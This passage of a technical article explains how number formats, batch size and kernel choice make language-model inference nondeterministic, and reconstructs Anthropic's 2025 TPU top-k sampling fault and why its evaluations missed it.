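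Overflow can break the guarantee. If an accumulator wraps around to negative numbers, the total is wrong but still the same in every order. If the accumulator instead stops at its maximum, the order matters. With a maximum of 32,767, adding 30,000, 10,000 and −10,000 in that sequence gives 22,767, while starting with the last two gives 30,000. Some older x86 processors stop at the maximum when they add pairs of int8 products in a 16-bit intermediate step. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra identify this as the reason int8 results can differ among x86 machines but not among the ARM chips they tested.

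Chen compared int8 with FP8 as the sums grew from 512 to 32,768 terms, using two kernels for each format and a separate set of random inputs for each. The share of outputs on which the two FP8 kernels disagreed rose from 8 to 53 percent. The int8 kernels disagreed on one to four of 524,288 outputs at every length, with no visible trend. FP8 products need floating-point addition, so each extra term gives the kernels another chance to round differently. Disagreement on half the outputs is far more than float32 addition should produce, which suggests that the FP8 hardware keeps fewer bits in its running total than float32 does.

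Because bfloat16 stores small values more accurately, the change from TPUv1 to TPUv2 made the served model more likely to behave like the tested one on average. It also made the totals depend on the order of additions, so running the same input twice may no longer give exactly the same token scores or probe reading.

### Floating-point steps in an int8 language model

Converting a language model to int8 does not by itself make it reproducible, because normally only the large matrix multiplications use integers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists several operations that run in float32 by default, including softmax and RMSNorm, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard size. Softmax and RMSNorm both contain long sums. In the models that Chen studied, attention and the final output layer also stayed in floating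 point.

Even the integer multiplications end with a floating-point step, because the kernel multiplies the exact total by two scale factors, one for the activations and one for the weights. One kernel can apply the factors one after the other, while another multiplies them together first, and the results can round differently. Chen gave identical int8 inputs to two such kernels, and their results differed for about five outputs in a million, never by more than one bfloat16 step.

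When Chen swapped one kernel for the other inside the vLLM engine and changed nothing else, the text of all 64 replies in the largest test changed. In the eight-prompt test, Chen also checked whether each kernel gave the same replies after a restart, and both did.

Chen then confirmed the cause by rounding every weight scale to a power of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so the order of the two multiplications no longer matters. After this change, all 24 replies Chen compared across the two model sizes were identical under both kernels. Seven of eight replies from a different engine, SGLang, still differed from vLLM's, because the engines differ in more than this kernel.

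The scale factors can also make one user's results depend on other users' requests. An engineer can fix activation scales in advance (static scales), or the server can compute them from the numbers it is processing (dynamic scales). *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a paper on the integrity of text databases, points out that if a dynamic scale covers a whole array, one input can change the computation for another in the same batch. Suppose the largest activation in one user's request is 2. The int8 step is then 2/127, or 0.0157, and an activation of 0.05 becomes 0.047. If another user's request joins the batch and contains an activation of 20, the step grows to 0.157 and the first user's 0.05 becomes zero. This change is much larger than any caused by the order of additions.

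Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Detent* that FP8 has the same weakness. Static scales avoid it, and so does giving each token its own scale. When reporting a safety result, it is therefore worth recording how the server sets its activation scales as well as the number format.

Engineers can also remove floating point altogether. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that uses integer arithmetic even for the square root in the normalisation step, so it produces the same bits whatever the order of additions. Most int8 models in use still do some of their arithmetic in floating point.

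### The thread-timing explanation

Even with greedy decoding, a user can send the same prompt to the same server twice and get different replies. The usual explanation used to be that a GPU splits a sum among many cores, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the total depends on the order in which their partial sums arrive. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Willison writes that he, like many others, had believed it.

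Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that timing is almost never the cause of nondeterminism. Timing matters only when a kernel uses atomic adds, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. A language model normally computes its token scores without atomic adds. Either a single core handles a whole sum, or the kernel combines the partial sums in a fixed order. The company repeated one bfloat16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical bit for bit.

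Cankaya's experiments support this for whole models. Repeated runs gave identical results for nearly every model tested when the GPU type, software, number format and batch size were fixed. Two A100 cards rented from different companies also agreed exactly. Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding step by step on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers, which would be impossible if those numbers depended on which core finished first.

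Some kernels do use atomic adds, and Cankaya traced the few unrepeatable results to ones that unpack certain integer-quantized weights. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) examines another exception, a kernel for LoRA, which customises a model by adding small weight matrices. Someone who serves a quantized or customised model can't rule out timing as a cause of unrepeatable results without checking which kernels the server uses.

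### How server load changes the order of additions

On most servers, the batch size varies between identical requests, which changes how kernels split their sums. The contents of the other requests in the batch usually don't affect the result, and Cankaya never saw them do so. Thinking Machines Lab traces the effect of batch size through the three operations in a language model that contain long sums.

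Normalisation is the simplest case. For each token, RMSNorm squares several thousand numbers, averages the squares and divides the original numbers by the square root of that average. When the batch contains many tokens, the kernel assigns each token to a single core, which adds up the squares in a fixed order. When there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits each token's sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle.

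Splitting a sum across cores can change the result in bfloat16. One core adding 256, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right gets 256. Two cores adding two terms each get 256 and 2, for a total of 258. The exact sum is 259, which rounds to 260 in bfloat16. Real kernels add in float32, where regrouping the terms changes only the last digits.

Matrix multiplication works in a similar way. The kernel divides the output into tiles, often 128 by 128 numbers, and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles, and an NVIDIA H100 has 132 cores, so more than half the cores would be idle. The kernel can use the idle cores by cutting each long sum into pieces, a technique called split-K. With very small batches, it may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which has its own order of additions.

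Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by multiplying a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, once alone and once as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference was this large because the inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. Adding their products in sequence gives running totals of around a billion that then almost cancel, and neighbouring float32 values at that size are 64 apart. The test proves that batch size changes the result, but it is a poor guide to the typical size of the change in a real model.

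Attention is the hardest case. To produce each new token, the model computes a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens in the conversation. Each request has only one new token, so there is little work to share among the cores unless the kernel splits the sum. The kernel might split a sum over 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, or into some other number of pieces, depending on how many cores are free.

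The grouping in attention can also depend on how the server has handled the request. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has already saved its results for 80 tokens when 48 more arrive. If the kernel treats the two parts separately, it needs five blocks, three for the first part and two for the second. If all 128 tokens had arrived together, it would have needed four. A repeated prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers just because the server still has part of it saved from the first time.

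Some kernels keep the same order of additions for every batch size, but they are generally slower. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a kernel that always splits its sums does unnecessary work on large batches, while one that never splits them leaves most of the GPU idle when there is only one request.

Thinking Machines Lab's claim that TPUs are affected too is plausible, since they also add in floating point and process requests in batches. But its experiments used GPUs, so they don't show how often a TPU's numbers change with load. The effect also varies on GPUs. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting prompt processing once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the software then chose the same kernels for every batch size. During token-by-token generation, however, two batch sizes gave matching results less often as the text got longer.

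### Tests under changing load

To see how much this matters for text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other 8.

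With kernels that keep the order of additions fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. This is good evidence that the ordinary kernels caused the variation. It would not rule out timing by itself, because the replacement kernels would also have removed any atomic adds in the ordinary ones. The repeated multiplications and Cankaya's fixed-batch runs rule out timing.

Because the replies became identical with the new kernels, the result also rules out another possible cause in this test, a change in which parts of the model process a token. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model a provider is running, notes that when experts have limited capacity, the other requests in a batch can affect which expert handles a token. New kernels wouldn't prevent this, because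 it replaces part of the computation instead of just rounding it differently. Other mixture-of-experts servers may be affected.

Xin and colleagues ran all 1,319 test problems of the GSM8K mathematics set through the SGLang engine at three levels of server load, again with greedy decoding. The load changed the text of the reply on 790 problems for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and on 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. It changed the final answer on 33 and 16 problems, respectively. The Qwen model's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent, even though the load changed 2.5 percent of its final answers.

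## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences don't change any tokens. A difference is more likely to change one when the two best candidates have nearly equal scores. Whether the new token matters depends on what the model writes after it.

### The flip condition

Suppose two serving configurations process exactly the same text. The first gives token v the logit z(v), and the second gives it z(v) + Δz(v), where Δz(v) is the perturbation from rounding. If token a has the highest logit in the first configuration, greedy decoding picks a different token in the second whenever some competitor b satisfies

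Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

A competing token overtakes the leader only if its logit's perturbation exceeds the leader's by more than the original gap between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove this condition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. The proof is simple algebra, so the condition holds for any chip or format, apart from exact ties, which software settles by a fixed rule. An error that raises every logit by the same amount does not change the leader, however large it is. The leader also stays the same if every logit moves by less than half the logit margin, the gap between the top two.

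For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Du and colleagues measured a typical perturbation of 0.026 per logit between bfloat16 and float16. If the perturbations of two logits were independent and followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.026, or about 0.037. The chance that the runner-up overtakes the leader would then be

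P(flip) = Φ(−margin / 0.037)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than x. With a margin of 0.01, the chance is 39 percent. With a margin of 0.2, it is about 1 in 40 million. Yet 0.2 is not a strong preference. If only two tokens were in the running, it would mean probabilities of 55 and 45 percent.

Real perturbations are neither independent nor Gaussian, and 0.026 is an average over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The second figure therefore means "very rarely" and isn't a usable error rate.

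The same reasoning gives a rough flip rate for a whole text. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives

flip rate ≈ ρ × s / 2

where ρ is the density of margins near zero and s is the average size of the change in the margin. The 2 is there because only a change that shrinks the margin can cause a flip, and Felicio found that about half of them do. Suppose 2 percent of tokens have a margin below 0.1, so that ρ is 0.2 per unit. With TinyLlama's perturbations, s is about 0.03, and the flip rate is 0.3 percent, or one token in 330.

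### Ties in bfloat16

bfloat16 has so few fraction bits that it often can't represent a small margin at all. Neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. Two candidates with exact scores of 12.03 and 12.02 both round to 12, and the software then has to break the tie, for example by taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. In float16 the scores round to 12.031 and 12.023, and the leader stays ahead.

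Such ties are common. Felicio ran 19 open models in bfloat16 and found that the top two tokens tied exactly at 0.15 to 6.21 percent of steps, depending on the model and the text. The median was 1.16 percent, or about one tie every 86 tokens. These measurements come from NVIDIA GPUs, but a TPU that saved its logits in bfloat16 should produce the same kind of ties because the gaps between values would be the same.

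Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie that changed a word. In one bfloat16 run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead, with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap in the first run was ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125. That is one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32, which suggests that a single rounding step decided the word. The Gaussian estimate for TinyLlama would put the chance of closing a gap that wide at about 1 in 3,000, so the estimate can understate the risk when logits move in whole steps.

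Random sampling doesn't remove the effect. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, and its rule might be to choose "know" if the number is below 0.4975. In the second run the cutoff is 0.4664, so the same draw gives a different word about 3 percent of the time. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities varied between runs of four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The variation was similar for all four models. Fu and colleagues conclude that how much a model is affected depends mainly on how often it is unsure of the next token and how long its replies are.

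### What follows a changed token

Once one run has produced "know" and the other "have", the two are processing different text. Their later logits differ because the words differ, and that difference can be far larger than any caused by rounding. The two answers may still make the same points in different words, but nothing in the computation guarantees it.

Khatri found that changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first token in 2.1 percent of cases. By the twentieth token, the two runs had diverged in 25 percent of cases. In float16 the figures were 0.4 and 3.6 percent, and in float32 no token changed in any of 5,610 cases per model. A third of the runs that diverged had done so by the fifth token, early enough to affect the opening of a refusal.

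### The same prompts in bfloat16 and float16

Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same prompts in bfloat16 and float16, using greedy decoding on the same GPU. They processed one prompt at a time and capped most replies at 256 tokens. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, so random variation can't explain the differences between formats.

Between 49 and 100 percent of prompts got different text, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the share was 49 percent for Mistral-7B, 59 percent for TinyLlama and 82 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. The 100 percent results came from Qwen-based models, including the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Yuan and colleagues tested. In float16, these models produced unstable and sometimes undefined internal values, which points to a problem with range rather than ordinary rounding. Yuan and colleagues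 got normal accuracy from the DeepSeek model in float16, so Du and colleagues' software may be partly responsible.

The comparison also includes a small change in the weights, because rounding TinyLlama's original float32 weights to bfloat16 and to float16 gives slightly different models. When both versions did all their arithmetic in float32, their replies still diverged on 12 percent of prompts. Most of the disagreement came from bfloat16. TinyLlama's bfloat16 replies matched its float32 replies on 42 percent of prompts, compared with 90 percent for float16.

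Different text often led to the same result. Qwen2.5-3B wrote different code for 73.8 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, but only 4 of 164 programs changed between passing and failing. The same model was much less stable on GSM8K. It solved nine of 100 problems only in bfloat16 and ten only in float16, so 19 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong, although its overall accuracy was 27 percent in bfloat16 and 28 percent in float16.

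The 19 percent figure may be unusually high. The prompts left out the chat formatting that the model was trained on, and the model got most of the problems wrong. Llama-3.2-3B was given its proper formatting and had an accuracy of 66 percent. Its answers changed between right and wrong on only 2 percent of problems.

Zhu and colleagues ran a broader test on larger models. They gave 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions to five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and compared the answers with those from a float32 reference run. Averaged over two NVIDIA chips and one AMD chip, bfloat16 changed 8 to 17 percent of final answers, depending on the model. float16 changed 4 to 6 percent, and float32 changed about 0.01 percent.

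### Where the decision changes

Du and colleagues also tried to find where in the model a rounding difference changes the answer. They measured the logit margin at the first differing token of each diverging TinyLlama prompt. The median was practically zero, and 30 of the 59 prompts had an exact tie. The median for agreeing prompts was 5.9, but they measured those margins at a randomly chosen token. Most tokens in any reply have a large margin, so the comparison overstates the difference.

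After the last of TinyLlama's 22 layers, the distance between the bfloat16 and float16 activations averaged 1.02 for prompts where the two formats produced different outputs and 1.14 for prompts where the outputs agreed. So an ordinary rounding error is enough to change the output when the top two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores.

In another test, they applied the output layer, which turns activations into logits, to the activations of earlier layers. This shows which token would rank first if the model stopped there. On diverging prompts, the two formats gave the same top token at least 93 percent of the time in every reported layer before the last, but only 76 percent of the time at the last layer. The top two tokens were almost always the same pair in both formats, and the disagreements came from their order.

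They then copied float16 activations into a bfloat16 run at a chosen point and ran the rest of the computation in bfloat16. The run should now choose the float16 token if the activations at that point determine the flip, and keep the bfloat16 token if the later arithmetic does. They used the 34 prompts whose flip recurred when they recomputed that single step.

| Where the float16 activations went in | Run chose the float16 token | Run kept the bfloat16 token |
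|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers (average) | about 36% | about 62% |
| Last layer | 65% | 26% |
| Final normalisation, just before the output layer | 71% | 21% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the output layer produces the flip, but the results fit better with a decision that forms over the last layer, the final normalisation and the output layer together. The last row of the table only partly supports their conclusion. After the final normalisation, only the output layer remains. Its input determined the token in 71 percent of cases, and its own arithmetic kept the bfloat16 token in 21 percent.

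The saved results for earlier tokens also affect which token the model picks. When Du and colleagues gave the bfloat16 model the results saved by the float16 run, it switched to the float16 token on 47.5 percent of the diverging prompts. Recomputing only the output layer in float32 at near-ties restored agreement on 22 of the 59 diverging prompts. When every large matrix multiplication used FP8, the same step raised agreement by only one prompt in 100, because the error from the rest of the model was too large.

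These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that error builds up through the whole network. Every layer can contribute to the error, but it changes the token only when the final margin between candidate tokens is small. The error may not build up smoothly. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, report that a tiny perturbation in the early layers either dies out completely or grows rapidly. That would help explain why the same change of arithmetic alters the answers to some prompts but not others.

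### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which gives rounding more chances to change a token. If every token had the same chance p of flipping, the chance that an n-token reply contained at least one flip would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a flip rate of 0.3 percent, that is 45 percent for a 200-token reply and practically 100 percent for a 5,000-token reply.

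Real replies don't follow this formula closely. Du and colleagues repeated their comparison on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, where TinyLlama's average reply grew from about 170 tokens to 606. Under the formula, the share of diverging prompts should have risen from 59 percent to about 96 percent, but it was 56 percent. Llama-3.2-3B also showed no meaningful increase. The test had only 50 prompts and used different problems, but such a large rise would have been hard to miss. Near-ties are probably concentrated in some replies rather than spread evenly across them.

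Length is therefore only part of the explanation, because reasoning models also seem to have near-ties more often. Du and colleagues found that reasoning models had about 1.7 times as many near-ties as ordinary chat models of the same size, and gave identical text in the two formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often. A change also has more chances to affect the answer in a long reply, since the model may try another method, make a new mistake or correct an earlier one.

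In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on two reasoning models and two ordinary ones. They used greedy decoding in twelve settings, which combined two types of NVIDIA GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and MATH-500.

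| DeepSeek model, twelve settings | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of reply length, AIME'24 (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Problems with differing replies, MATH-500 | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first difference, MATH-500 (token) | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

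The paper's summary describes the first two bfloat16 figures as variation of "up to" 9 percent in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length. Both are standard deviations, so the difference between the best and worst settings is larger. In the six settings that used A100 GPUs, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in bfloat16, or 36.7 to 53.3 percent. In float32, it solved 13 in all six.

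Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model, varied much less in bfloat16. On the same competition, the standard deviation was 1.71 points for its accuracy and 211 tokens for its reply length. Its replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, so part of the difference in length variation comes from the limit rather than the model.

Even float32 doesn't guarantee identical text. The DeepSeek model's float32 replies differed between settings on 24 percent of the hardest set of programming problems. Its accuracy on that set had a standard deviation of only 0.42 points, so nearly all of these differences did not affect the score. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method, which stores weights in 16 bits and computes in float32, was about as stable as full float32.

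### Why average accuracy can hide the changes

Rounding has no built-in preference for correct answers, so the gains and losses largely cancel. Suppose a share c of n answers changes between correct and incorrect, independently and equally often in each direction. The standard deviation of the shift in accuracy is then

√(c / n)

Du and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-3B had a churn of 19 percent on 100 problems, which would typically shift the average by about 4.4 percentage points. The measured shift of 1 point is well within that range. A larger test set makes the average more stable but does not make any individual answer more reliable. With the same churn on 10,000 problems, the typical shift would be only 0.44 points, although 1,900 answers would have changed.

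AIME'24 scores varied so visibly partly because the test is small, with each problem worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, nearly all of the DeepSeek model's bfloat16 replies differed somewhere, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 points.

Averaging over repeated sampled runs also reduces the variation. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's average accuracy across six settings fell from 1.72 points with 16 random samples per AIME'24 problem to 0.37 with 64. Random draws alone could produce differences of that size, so this test can't isolate the effect of rounding. The results still support Yuan and colleagues' advice to report averages over many samples when comparing models.

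## The 2025 precision fault in Claude's TPU servers

Researchers have mostly measured changed tokens in controlled tests of open models on GPUs, but one well-documented case comes from a commercial service running on TPUs. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the company's serving systems. One of them began with a mismatch between bfloat16 and float32 in the code that picks each token.

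Anthropic serves Claude on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for answers of equal quality on all three. The token-picking fault occurred only on TPUs.

### How the software picks a token

Claude usually draws its next token at random. Drawing from the whole vocabulary would sometimes produce nonsense, because thousands of very unlikely tokens can add up to a noticeable share of the probability. To exclude these tokens, top-p sampling ranks all tokens by probability, keeps the most probable until their total reaches a threshold p, and draws only from those. Anthropic typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999.

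If five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and p is 0.99, the software keeps the first four, which add up to 0.995, and discards the last. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method as "nucleus sampling", reports that the number of tokens worth keeping usually ranges from one to a thousand.

Since so few tokens matter, the software doesn't have to sort the whole vocabulary. It can first find the k most probable tokens, an operation called top-k selection, and apply the threshold to those. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes a sampling rule also called top-k, which draws from the k most probable tokens, but here the term means only the search for them. The search is awkward on TPUs because Anthropic splits each model across dozens of chips or more. The probabilities are spread across those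 chips, which have to exchange data to rank them.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

### A token lost between two formats

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The fault came from mixing two number formats. Claude computed its next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor, which handles most work other than matrix multiplication, is built for float32. XLA, the TPU's compiler, can therefore speed up a program by running some bfloat16 operations in float32. The setting that permits this, xla_allow_excess_precision, is on by default, according to the source code of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

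Extra precision is usually harmless in a single operation, but it can cause errors when two operations have to agree and only one of them uses it. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4010 and token B has 0.4000. Neighbouring bfloat16 values in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4004. An operation that compares the rounded values finds a tie, and may keep B because B comes first in the vocabulary. An operation that compares the float32 values ranks A first, but the software cannot choose A if it has already narrowed the candidates to B.

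The example is simplified, but it has the features Anthropic describes. Two operations that should have identified the same leading token ran at different precisions and gave different answers, and the leading token sometimes vanished from the candidates. The model's computation could have been fine up to that point, so a test that compared only Claude's logits with those of a trusted system could have missed the problem.

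The engineers added a workaround for the temperature-zero case. They later reduced the problem to a short test program, which they merged on 11 August 2025. The program showed that the compiler setting was working as designed, so the problem was not a compiler bug.

### The rewrite and the second fault

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code to remove the precision mismatch and improve the handling of tokens near the top-p cutoff. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. That workaround had been hiding a different fault in an operation called approximate top-k.

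Exact selection is slow on a TPU because more than 95 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity is in its matrix units, which can't sort. In *Faster Approx. Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) timed one case on a TPU v5e: selecting the largest 2 percent of a set of activations in Google's Gemma 2 9B model. Exact selection took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the activations, and the standard approximate method took 9 times as long. These measurements show why engineers wanted a shortcut, although the ratios for choosing tokens would be different.

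The approximate method comes from Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, a Google paper on fast similarity search. It divides the list into L groups, keeps only the largest number in each group, sorts those and returns the first k. A number that belongs in the top k is lost if a larger one is in the same group. Chern and colleagues estimate the recall, the share of the true top k that the method finds, as

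expected recall = ((L − 1) / L)^(k − 1)

The method needs about (k − 1) / (1 − r) groups to reach a target recall r. The default target in JAX, the Google numerical library that provides the operation, is 0.95, which requires about 780 groups for k = 40. The formula overestimates the number of groups needed because it counts both numbers as lost when two of the top k share a group, although the larger one survives. Samaga and colleagues derive a tighter bound that requires half as many groups.

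If tokens are spread at random among 780 groups, the 40th most probable token has about a 5 percent chance of being lost, because any of the 39 more probable tokens could share its group. The second most probable token has about a 0.13 percent chance. The most probable token can't be lost, because no token in its group is more probable. This fits Anthropic's reason for using the method, that any errors should affect only the least likely tokens.

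So the approximation could never have removed the leading token if it had worked as designed. In Anthropic's system, it sometimes removed that token because the operation occasionally returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same code gave correct results on a CPU. Anthropic says XLA caused the fault by compiling a valid program into faulty TPU instructions.

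Losing the top token can be much worse than an ordinary rounding flip, which replaces it with a token that has almost the same score. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.95, one alternative has 0.03, and all the others share 0.02. If the fault removes the top token, the alternative's chance of being chosen rises from 3 percent to 60 percent.

The August fault is therefore weak evidence about rounding. The mixed formats caused the dropped tokens of 2024 and led the engineers to rewrite the code, but the rewrite exposed a compiler bug in the selection step, and that bug caused the damage in August. The case shows that repairing a small numerical problem can have a large effect when the numerical code, the compiler and an old workaround depend on one another.

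### Which models were affected

The other two faults overlapped with this one in time, which made all three harder to diagnose.

| Fault | Claude models | Period in 2025 | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server pool | Sonnet 4 | from 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | Some short requests went to servers set up for a context window of 1 million tokens |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | A misconfigured speed optimisation on TPU servers |
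| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5 (confirmed); Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 (suspected) | from 25 or 26 August; rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | A compiler bug that the sampling rewrite exposed |

The routing error was unrelated to arithmetic. It initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and a load-balancing change on 29 August raised that to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic attributes the corrupted output to a misconfiguration, not a mismatch of number formats, although it looks more like a numerical fault than the routing error does. Tokens that should have been very rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer, received high probabilities.

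Anthropic does not say what share of requests the top-k fault affected, so its scale is unknown. The evidence about which models it affected is also uneven. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status-page notice of 9 September, lists Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected from 26 August to 5 September. In a fuller account eight days later, Anthropic confirmed the fault only in Haiku 3.5. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. For Opus 3, they relied on user reports that matched the symptoms.

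The top-k fault affected Anthropic's own service but not Claude as sold through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A customer who tested Haiku 3.5 through either platform in late August would not have detected the fault, because both served the model under the same name but with a different configuration.

Anthropic then replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k and moved some additional operations to float32. The investigation had found that exact top-k was no longer too inefficient to use, and the company accepted a small loss of efficiency. It warned that the correct version might include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so a few users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

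### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and release the change to a small group. None of these steps caught the degradation that users were reporting, partly because, according to Anthropic, Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A wrong token in the middle of a calculation may lead to an odd sentence but then the right answer, which a benchmark marks as correct.

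The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a fault ruins one answer in 100, a model that normally gets 80 percent of questions right will score 0.8 percentage points lower on average. On a 1,000-question test, the score's standard error is about 1.3 points, so the test would probably not reveal the drop. The top-k fault was even harder to catch because it depended on batch size and on which operations ran before and after it. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

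User complaints were the better signal, but they were hard to interpret. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's routine load-balancing change.

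No published measurement shows whether any of this changed Claude's refusals or the outputs of its safety classifiers, though in principle it could have. If the first token of a refusal disappeared from the candidates, the reply could begin in a way the model would almost never have chosen, but the model might still refuse a sentence later. Anthropic's safety evaluations found no problem, which is little reassurance because its quality benchmarks also missed a fault that the company later confirmed.

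### Better ways to catch such faults

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, build faster debugging tools, and keep asking users for reports. Testing the live service is the most useful of these changes for a fault like the one in top-k, because a separate test system may never use the batch sizes that trigger it. In response to the corrupted output, the company added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

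Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, thought the plan relied too much on evaluations. In remarks quoted by InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), he pointed to an apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program against a known correct result. He was judging from the code Anthropic had published, so he may have underestimated its internal testing. But his argument applies well to this fault, because the most probable token must always be among the candidates, and a single violation proves that something is wrong. If the fault struck once in 100,000 tokens, a check of a million tokens would find it about ten times on average, without measuring answer quality.

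Such a check has to run inside the compiled program that serves users, because a test of the selection step alone might compile differently and pass. It also has to find the maximum in the same number format as the selection step, or it could recreate the mismatch of December 2024 and raise false alarms.

Another approach is to compare a serving system with a slower, trusted one at each stage of the computation. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved "silent errors" in the vLLM and SGLang engines, which are faults that made outputs worse without any error message. They attributed about 19 percent to numerical precision alone and the rest to mistakes in the engine, the model code or the kernels. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30 percent of its accuracy on a benchmark when run in vLLM, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

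Their diagnostic tool, EKKA, has to separate real bugs from ordinary rounding. For each component of the model, it calculates

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

Here X_T is the suspect system's output and X_R is the trusted system's output, both in low precision. Y_R is the trusted system's output in full precision, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If R is near 1, the suspect system's output differs from the full-precision result by about as much as rounding alone would cause. The tool looks for the first component after which R stays high. On a benchmark of real faults, its first diagnosis was right 80 percent of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case.

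EKKA examines the model and its kernels, so it would have had trouble with Claude's top-k fault, which occurred after the model had produced its probabilities. Recording intermediate values could also have made the fault disappear, as debugging tools sometimes did. A monitoring system for refusals would therefore need to compare the tokens the live service selects, as well as the numbers inside the model.

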